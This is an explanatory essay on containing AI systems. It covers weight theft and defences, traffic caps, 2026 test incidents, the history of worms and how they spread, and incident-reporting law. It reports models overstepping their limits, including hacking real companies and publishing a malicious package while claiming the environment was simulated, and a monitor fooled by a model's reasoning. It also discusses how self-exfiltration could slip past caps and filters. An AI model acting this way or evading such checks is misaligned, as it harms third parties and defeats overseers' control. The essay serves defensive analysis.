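A thief can copy weights in minutes, but only after gaining access to the file. For a closed model, the argument that AI can't be contained because software is easy to copy therefore depends on an unstated premise, that a copy gets off the developer's machines. This can happen if the developer publishes the weights, a thief takes them, an operator exposes them by mistake, or the AI system sends them out itself.

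Nearly every model now outside its developer's control, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, is there because it was published, which requires no security failure. Known thefts are few. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, reported that one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recalled. These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak required hacking the developer. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and someone posted them online. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

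Operators' mistakes have so far exposed things other than model weights. In March 2026, draft documents about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model became public because the company's publishing software made files public by default, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that Anthropic exposed the source code of its coding tool the same month, and that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. The group could use the model, but nobody has reported that it took the weights. A similar mistake in the settings of the storage that holds the weights would be far more serious.

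A model only produces tokens, and the scaffold that carries out its commands usually runs on another machine, so running on a server does not by itself let a model read the weights file there. The risk comes mainly from agents that developers use on their own infrastructure, where an agent may have some of an engineer's access. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among eight pathways to catastrophe and argues that the company would catch an attempt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from doing this.

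### The main defences and what they cost

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Most have worked against real targets. Strong protection against one kind of attack may not stop another, so a laboratory with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and machines access the weights. A developer can keep every copy on a small number of monitored servers and give staff an interface that lets them use the model but not copy the weights. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. Restricting access slows research. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of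 people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable.

An operator can also disconnect the machines. Under RAND's strictest level, weights that are not in production use stay on a completely isolated network, and even authorised staff cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room. Since customers cannot reach a disconnected model, isolation suits backups, tests and unreleased models better than a commercial service. Isolation also takes a long time to arrange. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft written with the help of frontier laboratories, begins with buildings and hardware because developers have to plan these years ahead. Isolation protects only what is outside the room. Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a disconnected AI could still tamper with its tests, the programs monitoring it and the hardware, which somebody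 might later reuse.

Encryption can make a stolen file useless. The technique, called confidential computing, works roughly as follows.

1. The operator stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. When a server needs the model, its chip signs a report of its own identity and of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. A separate key server compares the report with a list of approved chips and programs. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key.
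4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the server's other software and its administrators cannot read.

The encrypted file is still easy to copy, so premise 1 remains true, but premise 2 becomes false because the copy will not run on anyone else's machines. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use. It slows the model somewhat and makes faults harder to diagnose. A thief might instead find a flaw in the chip or take over the key server, and encryption does not prevent a person or program from misusing the model on the approved machines.

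### Caps on outgoing traffic

A traffic cap works against every theft over the network, however the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have sent out more than 10 gigabytes of weights.

Suppose that a developer's monitoring would catch any unexplained traffic above 1 megabit per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 93 days to leave, or about nine days with tenfold compression. If the defenders have a 5% chance of detecting the leak on any given day, a thief who needs 93 days would succeed less than 1% of the time, and one who needs nine days would succeed more than 60% of the time.

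Tenfold compression is plausible for weights stored at 16 bits per parameter, since Brown and colleagues compressed a small model about 16-fold with little loss after some retraining. Weights already stored at 4 bits have less room to shrink. Brown and colleagues also tested defences and preferred a hidden watermark in the weights, which takes few resources to add and can help investigators trace a stolen copy to its source, but does not prevent theft.

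The main difficulty is deciding which traffic is "unexplained". A server that writes 3,000 tokens per second sends out only about 0.1 megabits of text per second, and would take two and a half years to send a terabyte. But a company with 10,000 such servers sends its customers a gigabit of text every second, which adds up to a terabyte in a little over two hours. A cap on the company's total traffic is therefore useless unless the company can tell real answers from weights disguised as answers. Images, voice and video make this harder because they use far more bandwidth than text.

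*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing all text before it leaves the developer's machines. Ordinary language compresses much better than weights do, so the developer can set a far lower cap on outgoing data without delaying its customers. In the strictest version, the most capable model answers only a limited number of short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply. This is close to Yampolskiy's older proposal to restrict an AI to yes-or-no answers, but customers still get complete text.

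RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some said they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others said they would not work and would badly harm legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that both groups could be right, but about different companies. A very low cap is practical for a laboratory that keeps its best model for a few hundred employees, but not for one that serves video to the public.

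### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted these and other measures into five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a system at that level could probably withstand. A developer must meet all the requirements of the lower levels before claiming a higher one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, basic encryption |
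| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that prevent copying, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, output limits built into the hardware, four layers |
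| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of stored weights, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state, which would mean that confinement is infeasible against such an attacker. The evidence for and against this second view is poor because most state operations never become public.

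Leading laboratories do not claim to be near the top of this scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December, which cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against them.

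The exception for insiders in effect extends to many outsiders. The blog ailabwatch argued about an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that when many insiders can access a system, many outsiders can too, because they can often hack an employee's account or computer.

On this evidence, a determined state could probably steal a leading model today. That would be a failure of confinement, but the model would not immediately spread as the argument from copying predicts. The state would have good reason to guard such a valuable model, so the number of organisations holding the weights might go from one to two. The danger is that the second holder might drop the safeguards or protect the file less well.

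### Models that cannot leave their hardware

All these defences try to contain something that is easy to copy. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described an alternative called "mortal computation", in which the model could not be copied.

Digital chips are built to behave identically, so a weights file that works on one works on any other of the same kind. Analogue circuits, which calculate with continuously varying voltages or currents, differ slightly from one another. If a network learned on one analogue device, its parameters would adjust to that device's quirks and work poorly on another. When the device failed, what the network had learned would be lost. Hinton wanted to save electricity, since such hardware might run a very large network on a few watts. But the hardware would also make premise 1 false, and a thief would have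 to take the machine itself.

Copying makes large systems practical, so nobody builds them this way. To train a frontier model quickly, a developer has many groups of chips process different text at the same time and combines the resulting updates, which works only if every group holds the same weights. The developer then serves millions of customers from thousands of identical copies. With a mortal model, the developer would have to train each new device separately to imitate the old one's answers. The standard training method also requires an exact description of the calculation, which is not available for an irregular analogue circuit, and Hinton's alternative method has not matched the standard one at scale.

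Confidential computing restricts a model to approved chips with far less sacrifice, but the restriction is weaker because anyone with the decryption key can remove it.

### The test incidents of 2026

Confinement also means keeping a system's actions inside a boundary. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the same outside partner had built all four tests. Each test gave a model a fictional target to break into and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

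Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional company in it. An internal research model decided it was looking at a replica of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised this was wrong. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything around it was simulated while publishing a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic first blamed the incidents mostly on operational failure. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whichever way let them continue.

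Anthropic does not report that any of the models tried to copy its weights, and it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The weights stayed where they belonged, but the models could still do harm elsewhere through an ordinary internet connection. Even perfect protection of the weights solves only part of the problem if the model can send commands to other computers.

Such failures are also easy to miss. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs that might have had internet access, and found six in which a model attacked a real system. The company did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. Mowshowitz noted that it had begun looking only after events at OpenAI prompted it to. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring programs, tested on the old records, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify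 the environment as simulated.

Other laboratories have had similar trouble. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face. In a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, although Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it access.

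Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models in those tests had no barrier to defeat, which is good evidence against the view that capable models always break out. However, the incidents give little reason to expect barriers to hold, since experienced people believed for months that one was in place.

### Software with proofs

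Some barriers have flaws that a capable system could find. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched public records of software flaws for major sandboxing products, which are programs meant to confine other programs. Every product they checked had shown a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of these products would contain an intelligence greater than a human's.

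A mathematical proof that software is secure would hold against any intelligence, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, but such proofs have taken a lot of labour. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a small kernel, which is the core program of an operating system and controls what all other programs on a computer may do. Verifying its code, which was under 10,000 lines, took 20 person-years.

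In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the desired property false. A small, separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude to get the proofs right.

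The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does everything its specification requires. The new proofs cover narrower properties, for example that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Attackers have long used memory errors to break into computers, so these proofs are useful, but a program without memory errors can still send a secret to the wrong person.

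A proof about software would not have prevented the four test incidents in 2026 either, because in each one someone had set up the test environment wrongly. Operators can also check configurations automatically. For example, a program inside every test environment can try to reach the internet before the test starts. This check needs no advanced mathematics and would probably have caught all four errors.

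### Whether AI makes confinement easier or harder

AI gives both attackers and defenders better tools. In an open letter in August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, technology firms and other companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026). The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) found that offensive cyber ability drove more of the changes in Anthropic's August risk report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security, although the company's policy has no formal threshold for it. Unlike a bank, an AI laboratory must also guard against the system it is trying to confine, which may itself be an expert hacker.

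Defenders have advantages too. They can read their own source code, control how much of it there is, and use a new model to check it for flaws before anyone outside has the model. But developers keep adding code, much of it now written by AI, and each addition can introduce new flaws, so even a patient defender may never find them all.

Whether AI makes confinement easier or harder probably depends on how much a developer is willing to rebuild. AI makes it harder if the laboratory leaves its weights within reach of a large, constantly changing network, because attackers need only one way through and can now search for it with little effort. If the laboratory instead puts its weights behind a small program that has been proved correct, on approved chips and with a low traffic cap, AI makes confinement easier than it was in 2024, when writing the proof would have taken years. Most laboratories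 are closer to the first case. Even in the second, the proof would not protect against bribery and blackmail.

### Abilities can leave without the weights

Perfectly confining a model would still not keep its abilities from spreading, partly because people know the techniques used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. This knowledge is harder to lock up than weights, which sit in one file, because it is spread over code, documents, messages and experienced staff. Some of it can pass to a rival in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report identifies 44 ways of stealing it and proposes another five levels of protection.

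Customers can also collect a model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. A traffic cap would not stop them, because the answers they collect are what the model's developer sells. The imitation is usually worse than the original, as Brown and colleagues note, but it can be good enough to matter.

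Other developers also reach the same abilities independently, and some publish their models' weights. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, the ability most relevant to escape.

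So even if a developer had confined a new model perfectly from the day of its release, anyone with enough chips could have downloaded something about as good on general benchmarks roughly three months later. The delay is longer for models that stay inside a laboratory. Mowshowitz describes one from Anthropic's August report, called only "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company did not plan to release. The delay would also grow if laboratories prevented distillation, but nobody has measured by how much.

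Confinement therefore gives defenders months before attackers have an equally strong model, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. Six months may be enough for software companies to repair the flaws that a new model can find, but it is not enough to replace the computers in a country's hospitals.

A government could try to lengthen the delay by banning the publication of model weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the two companies oppose such bans despite having quite different interests. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its own best models closed. A ban in one country also would not bind developers in another, and the leading open-weight model is Chinese.

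Published weights cannot be recalled. RAND left them out of its security levels because guarding particular copies of a public model has no value. Suppose researchers discover, a year after a model's release, that it can help people do something very dangerous. If the model is closed, its developer can change its safeguards or switch it off the same afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download and publish a safer version, but everyone who already has the old file can keep using it.

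## How self-spreading software has been stopped, and when it has not

Nobody has yet had to remove an AI system that spread itself across other people's computers, so the best evidence on whether people can remove self-copying software once it has spread comes from ordinary worms, which defenders have fought since 1988. Cohen's theorems give an upper limit on how far such a program could spread. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument from copying depend on how fast worms spread in practice and how fast people remove them.

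### Growth and removal

Premise 3 compares b, the daily rate at which each running copy sets up new ones, with d, the daily rate at which defenders remove them. After t days, the number of copies is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

The number of copies falls only if the removal rate, d, is greater than the copying rate, b. If the copies double every three days when nobody interferes, b is ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.231 per day. To hold the number steady, defenders must match that rate, which means removing about 21% of the running copies every day. If they raise d to twice b, or 0.462 per day, they remove about 37% of the copies every day. The population then halves every three days, and 10,000 copies take about 40 days to fall to one.

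Near the threshold, a small change in effort makes a large difference. Defenders who remove 25% of copies a day are also making progress, but they need more than five months to get from 10,000 copies to one. If they start two weeks late, they face 25 times as many copies. If they stop when one copy is left, it can become 10,000 again in another 40 days.

The formula gives averages, and chance matters when few copies remain. At the 37% rate, the last running copy has about a 60% chance of being gone by day 40. The defenders would have to continue until about day 50 to be 95% sure that none are left running, even if their estimates of b and d were exactly right.

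### The Morris worm, 1988

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that got into computers through flaws in common network programs and by guessing passwords. It often reinfected the same machines until they were too busy running copies of it to do anything else. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm disrupted most major US research centres.

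University computer experts removed it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have made it far more harmful.

Nobody confined the Morris worm, but it came closer to eradication than the other two outbreaks described here. The internet was small, many sites had someone who could take the program apart and repair the flaws it used, and nobody was releasing improved versions. A floppy disk with the worm's source code survives in a California museum, so the worm, like smallpox, does not meet the strict definition of eradication. The stored copy is harmless because hardly anyone still runs the kinds of computer it could infect. Premise 4, that one surviving copy is enough to restart the spread, is therefore false in this case.

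### Slammer, 2003

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft database software, for which a patch had been available for about six months. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Infections by Code Red, a large worm of 2001, had doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000. To stop Slammer's early growth by cleaning alone, defenders would have had to clean each machine within about 12 seconds of infection.

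Slammer spread so fast because it was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. An infected machine could send packets to random addresses without waiting for replies, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each target first. After about three minutes Slammer's growth slowed, largely because its traffic had filled the available bandwidth. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights.

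Many sites were blocking the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that Slammer used within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same research team, explains that this reduced the traffic but did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Conditions for blocking were also unusually good, because little else of importance used that port. If Slammer had used the port for web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm.

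Slammer was therefore never confined, though the filters suppressed its activity. Because the worm stayed only in memory, an administrator could remove it by patching and restarting the server. Confirming that every copy was gone was much harder. A mistake in Slammer's random-number generator made each copy probe only part of the internet, so researchers watching one network could not list all the infected machines. Moore and colleagues add that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped probing once it had infected every machine it could. If Slammer had done this after 10 minutes, many of the infected machines might never have been identified.

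### How fast a quarantine has to be

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) examined whether a faster defence could have worked by simulating a worm loosely based on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine sending 10 probes per second. A defence counted as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, with 95% certainty.

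One study tested two methods of stopping a worm. Blacklisting refuses all traffic from machines known to be infected, and it worked only if every other machine received each new address within 20 minutes. Filtering refuses any traffic that contains the worm's code, and it still worked if it started within two hours of the outbreak. Filtering allows more time because defenders who have one sample can block every copy, while a blacklist needs a new entry for each infected machine.

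The 20-minute limit follows from the growth model. The internet's standard address system has 2³² addresses, so a machine that sends r probes per second to random ones, among N vulnerable machines, finds a victim at a rate of:

β = r × N ÷ 2³² per second

With 10 probes per second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, an infected machine finds a victim about every 20 minutes. If the blacklist cuts it off sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, so R is below 1. For Slammer, with the observed average of 4,000 probes per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the same formula gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, which is close to the real figure.

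Faster worms leave defenders much less time. To keep infections to 10% when a worm sent 100 probes per second, defenders had to start filtering within 18 minutes or blacklisting within 3 minutes. At 1,000 probes per second, even filtering had to begin within 2 minutes. All these figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defense.

Moore and colleagues then dropped that assumption, using a map of the real internet from 2001 and filters that started after two hours. When three-quarters of networks filtered traffic at the edge of their customers' systems, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. The worm spread much less when the largest internet carriers did the filtering, because most traffic crosses their networks. Filtering by the top 20 carriers kept it to a minority of machines, and filtering by the top 40 kept it to less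 than 5%.

The top 100 carriers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a faster worm, sending 100 probes per second, still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining 0.3%, however quickly the carriers reacted. The simulations support premise 3 for very fast worms. For slower worms, they suggest that quarantine is hard but possible if the carriers have agreed on it and installed automatic filters before the outbreak.

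### Conficker, from 2008

Conficker spread more slowly than Slammer, and defenders had time to organise. In October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared, Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw that Conficker used, but roughly 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then a second version was also spreading on USB drives and by guessing weak passwords.

Each computer infected with the Conficker worm tried 250 new internet domain names a day in search of instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of them to command the whole botnet, so defenders had to block them all, every day. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names took on this job together, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. The security firm FireEye, working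 with Microsoft and other companies, had tried the same thing against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008. This worked for about two weeks, but FireEye lacked the money to continue, and the criminals regained control.

Conficker's author soon responded with a version, released in early 2009, that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, many of them run by individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to get those countries to cooperate, and largely succeeded. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so a single name the defenders missed would have reached about 1% of the computers that day. But the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. The author had installed it on nearly a million machines, and in April 2009 used some of them to sell fake antivirus software.

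The group considered its greatest success to be keeping the author from controlling the botnet, and its greatest failure to be not getting the infected computers cleaned. Between 5 and 13 million were still infected a year after the worm's release. The worm kept spreading after its author was cut off because a copy needed no instructions to infect another computer. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that infections in most countries did not peak until around the end of 2010, when the worm had apparently run out of easy targets.

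After that, infections fell slowly, by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, in the median country. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years. At that rate, a million infections would take almost 30 years to fall to one. Asghari and colleagues judged that infections fell even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, so much of the decline may have come from people buying new machines.

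Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to warn the owners of infected computers and help clean the machines. Countries with such centres did no better than others at removing Conficker. Internet providers may have thought that a botnet nobody controlled did not justify the cost of contacting customers. They still had some reason to act, because about 15% of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus infections, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker infections. Part of that overlap may come from different computers sharing an address.

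Conficker is still spreading in 2026, mainly where computers are hard to replace. Carhart and Hoff, two investigators at the industrial security firm Dragos, describe factories and other sites that run decades-old Windows machines in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026). Some of these machines can't run modern antivirus software, and switching one off may halt production or endanger people. Carhart writes in a note on the paper, *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), that it is not uncommon to find 10 to 70 different worms at a single company.

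Cleaning such a network often fails because somebody brings the worm back on a USB drive or a contractor's laptop. Isolation can also help a worm spread. WannaCry, which caused worldwide disruption in 2017, tries to reach a certain web address and stops spreading if it succeeds. A researcher slowed the worm on the open internet by registering that address. Carhart and Hoff point out that WannaCry can't reach the address from a network with no outside connection, so it keeps spreading there.

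Defenders mainly limited what Conficker's author could do with it, by blocking domain names. They neither confined nor eradicated it, but the number of infected machines fell over many years through patches, antivirus software and the replacement of old computers.

### Limited hosts, reinfection and stored copies

The formula with b and d assumes that there are always more machines to infect. In reality the supply runs out, and a machine that somebody has cleaned but not patched can catch the worm again. If i is the infected share of all suitable machines, a better equation is:

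di/dt = b × i × (1 − i) − d × i

The factor (1 − i) slows growth as the worm uses up its targets. Defenders can also slow growth by patching machines, because a worm that searches at random then finds vulnerable ones less often. In the example with a three-day doubling time, patching half of the suitable machines halves b, so defenders need to remove only about 11% of copies a day to keep the number steady.

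If defenders remove copies at a rate d that is lower than the rate b at which copies multiply, the infected share of suitable machines settles at 1 − d/b. When b is twice d, half of these machines are infected at any time, even though each infection ends.

Mozi is a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that has no central controller. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update meant to shut it down. *MoZombie*, a paper by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day about two years later, in line with other researchers' counts from 2019 and 2022.

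The average Mozi infection lasted only 49 hours. If every infection had the same chance of ending at any moment, about 39% would end each day, slightly more than the 37% that eliminates the copies in the three-day example. But the total stayed roughly level because about 6,000 new infections a day replaced those that ended. Some of the new infections were probably reinfections, and others were on old devices that people had newly connected. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014.

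Some infections are also harder to remove than the average suggests. Half of the Mozi infections ended within about 10 hours, but 83 especially well-connected hosts stayed infected throughout the measurement period, and 71% of the other hosts had at least one of these 83 in their contact lists. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that removing such hosts could seriously disrupt the network. In most outbreaks, though, defenders probably find the easy copies first, so d falls as they continue.

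Neither equation includes stored copies. In the three-day example, if defenders remove 37% of running copies a day and somebody starts one more copy from an old backup every day, the number of running copies hovers around four for as long as the defenders keep up their work.

### How AI systems differ from worms

An AI system that carries its own weights would spread more slowly than a worm like Slammer, which would give defenders more time to remove each copy. The lossless Kimi K3 file is about four billion times the size of Slammer, and a copy needs suitable chips as well as a way into the machine. Worms therefore don't prove that nobody could recall an AI system that had spread, although people sometimes cite them as proof.

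| Program | Doubling time | Average time to remove a copy if numbers are to stay level |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Guan and colleagues' experimental AI worm | 1.6 days | 2.3 days |
| AI copies that rent chips and each earn twice their rent | 1 month | 6 weeks |

A human team could respond in time to either of the AI examples, though not to Slammer. For the first AI example, the team would have to be faster than usual. Companies now take roughly 10 days to notice an intrusion. If they took that long on average to find and remove a copy of the worm in that example, each copy would set up about four others first. The AI figures are less certain than those for the real worms, because one comes from a test network without defenders and the other from assumed earnings.

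Hardware also limits where an AI system could hide. Conficker has lasted longest on old, unmonitored computers, which are among the machines least able to run a large model. Conficker's author limited its use of memory and network capacity so that owners would not notice it. A large model cannot hide this way, because it fills expensive chips that other people usually want to use. Smaller models could change this if they become capable enough to spread through household devices. Mozi gives some idea of how long such devices can stay infected.

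An AI system might have an advantage over a worm because it could change its methods when defenders close a hole. Conficker also changed, but a person wrote each new version, and that took weeks. Since the working group cut the author off from the surviving copies, they have kept using their methods from 2009. Mozi no longer changes either, and the newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022. An AI copy could look for a new flaw and write the code to exploit it without contacting anyone. Cutting copies off from their controller worked best against Conficker, but it would achieve much less against an AI system.

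Adaptation would also weaken filters. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm rewrites itself for each victim, no single sample identifies it, and filtering becomes no better than blacklisting. In their main simulation, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes. An AI system could vary its methods of attack as well as its code. Its weights would be harder to disguise, because each copy has to be sent a very large file or download one.

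The main delay in these outbreaks was in installing patches, not writing them. Patches for Slammer and Conficker existed before either worm appeared. During the Code Red outbreak, owners took 16 days to patch most affected machines, and thousands were still unpatched after six weeks. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and write patches faster, but this will help only if owners install the patches faster too. The factories that Carhart and Hoff describe may have only one or two chances a year to do that.

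The slow clean-up of Conficker is in one respect a poor guide to how people would respond to a dangerous AI system. After 2009 most people had little reason to fear the worm, and nobody was prepared to shut down a factory or disconnect thousands of households to remove it. If an AI system were actively doing harm, emergency measures could be much harsher, and computer owners would have a stronger motive to look for it.

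## Shutting down an AI system that has already spread

To remove an AI system that has spread, defenders would have to notice it, find out what it is and who is behind it, cut it off from the machines it runs on, delete its files and confirm that none remain. These steps would overlap, since defenders would probably start disconnecting machines before they knew who was responsible. Delaying the early steps makes the later ones harder, because the copies keep multiplying.

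### Noticing it

California's SB 53 requires the developer of a large AI model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has happened. Under both laws, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

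These deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, and companies typically take about 10 days to detect an intrusion. The table shows the factor by which the copies would multiply in that time if they did not run out of suitable machines. Guan and colleagues' worm doubled every 1.6 days on its test network, while copies that rent their chips might double once a month.

| Time before the report | Doubling every 1.6 days | Doubling every month |
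|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 3.7 times | 1.07 times |
| 15 days | 660 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 days unnoticed, then 72 hours | 280 times | 1.35 times |
| 10 days unnoticed, then 15 days | 50,000 times | 1.8 times |

Either reporting deadline is acceptable for a system that has to rent its computers. The 15-day limit is far too long for a fast worm, although a developer could report sooner.

A bigger weakness is that many escapes would not count as critical safety incidents at all. Both laws list the same four kinds:

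1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model evades its developer's control.
3. People lose control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
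4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

If a model copies itself onto a thousand rented servers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer probably has no duty to report it. The laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training the model in the earlier example on 30 trillion tokens took about a fifth of that, and models small enough for household devices take much less. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

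Both laws require only developers to report, so a cloud company that finds a strange model on its servers does not have to. The state offices that receive the reports may pass them to other parts of government, but neither law requires the offices to warn the companies whose machines might be running the copies.

The first real test of California's incident-reporting law came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research group, said it was "far from clear" whether the attack met the threshold. It added that a similar law in Illinois defines incidents in the same way.

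OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself. It then asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. It would cover a repeat of that attack, but not a copy that paid for its own server under a false name, because that copy would not have broken into anything.

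### Working out who is responsible

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests, according to the broadcaster KQED. A victim can therefore protect its own network without knowing who the attacker is. Removing an AI system from many networks takes more information. If defenders know which model they are facing, they know what hardware it needs, what files to search for, and whether an AI company can disable it by refusing its requests. Governments also need to know whether a hostile state is behind the system.

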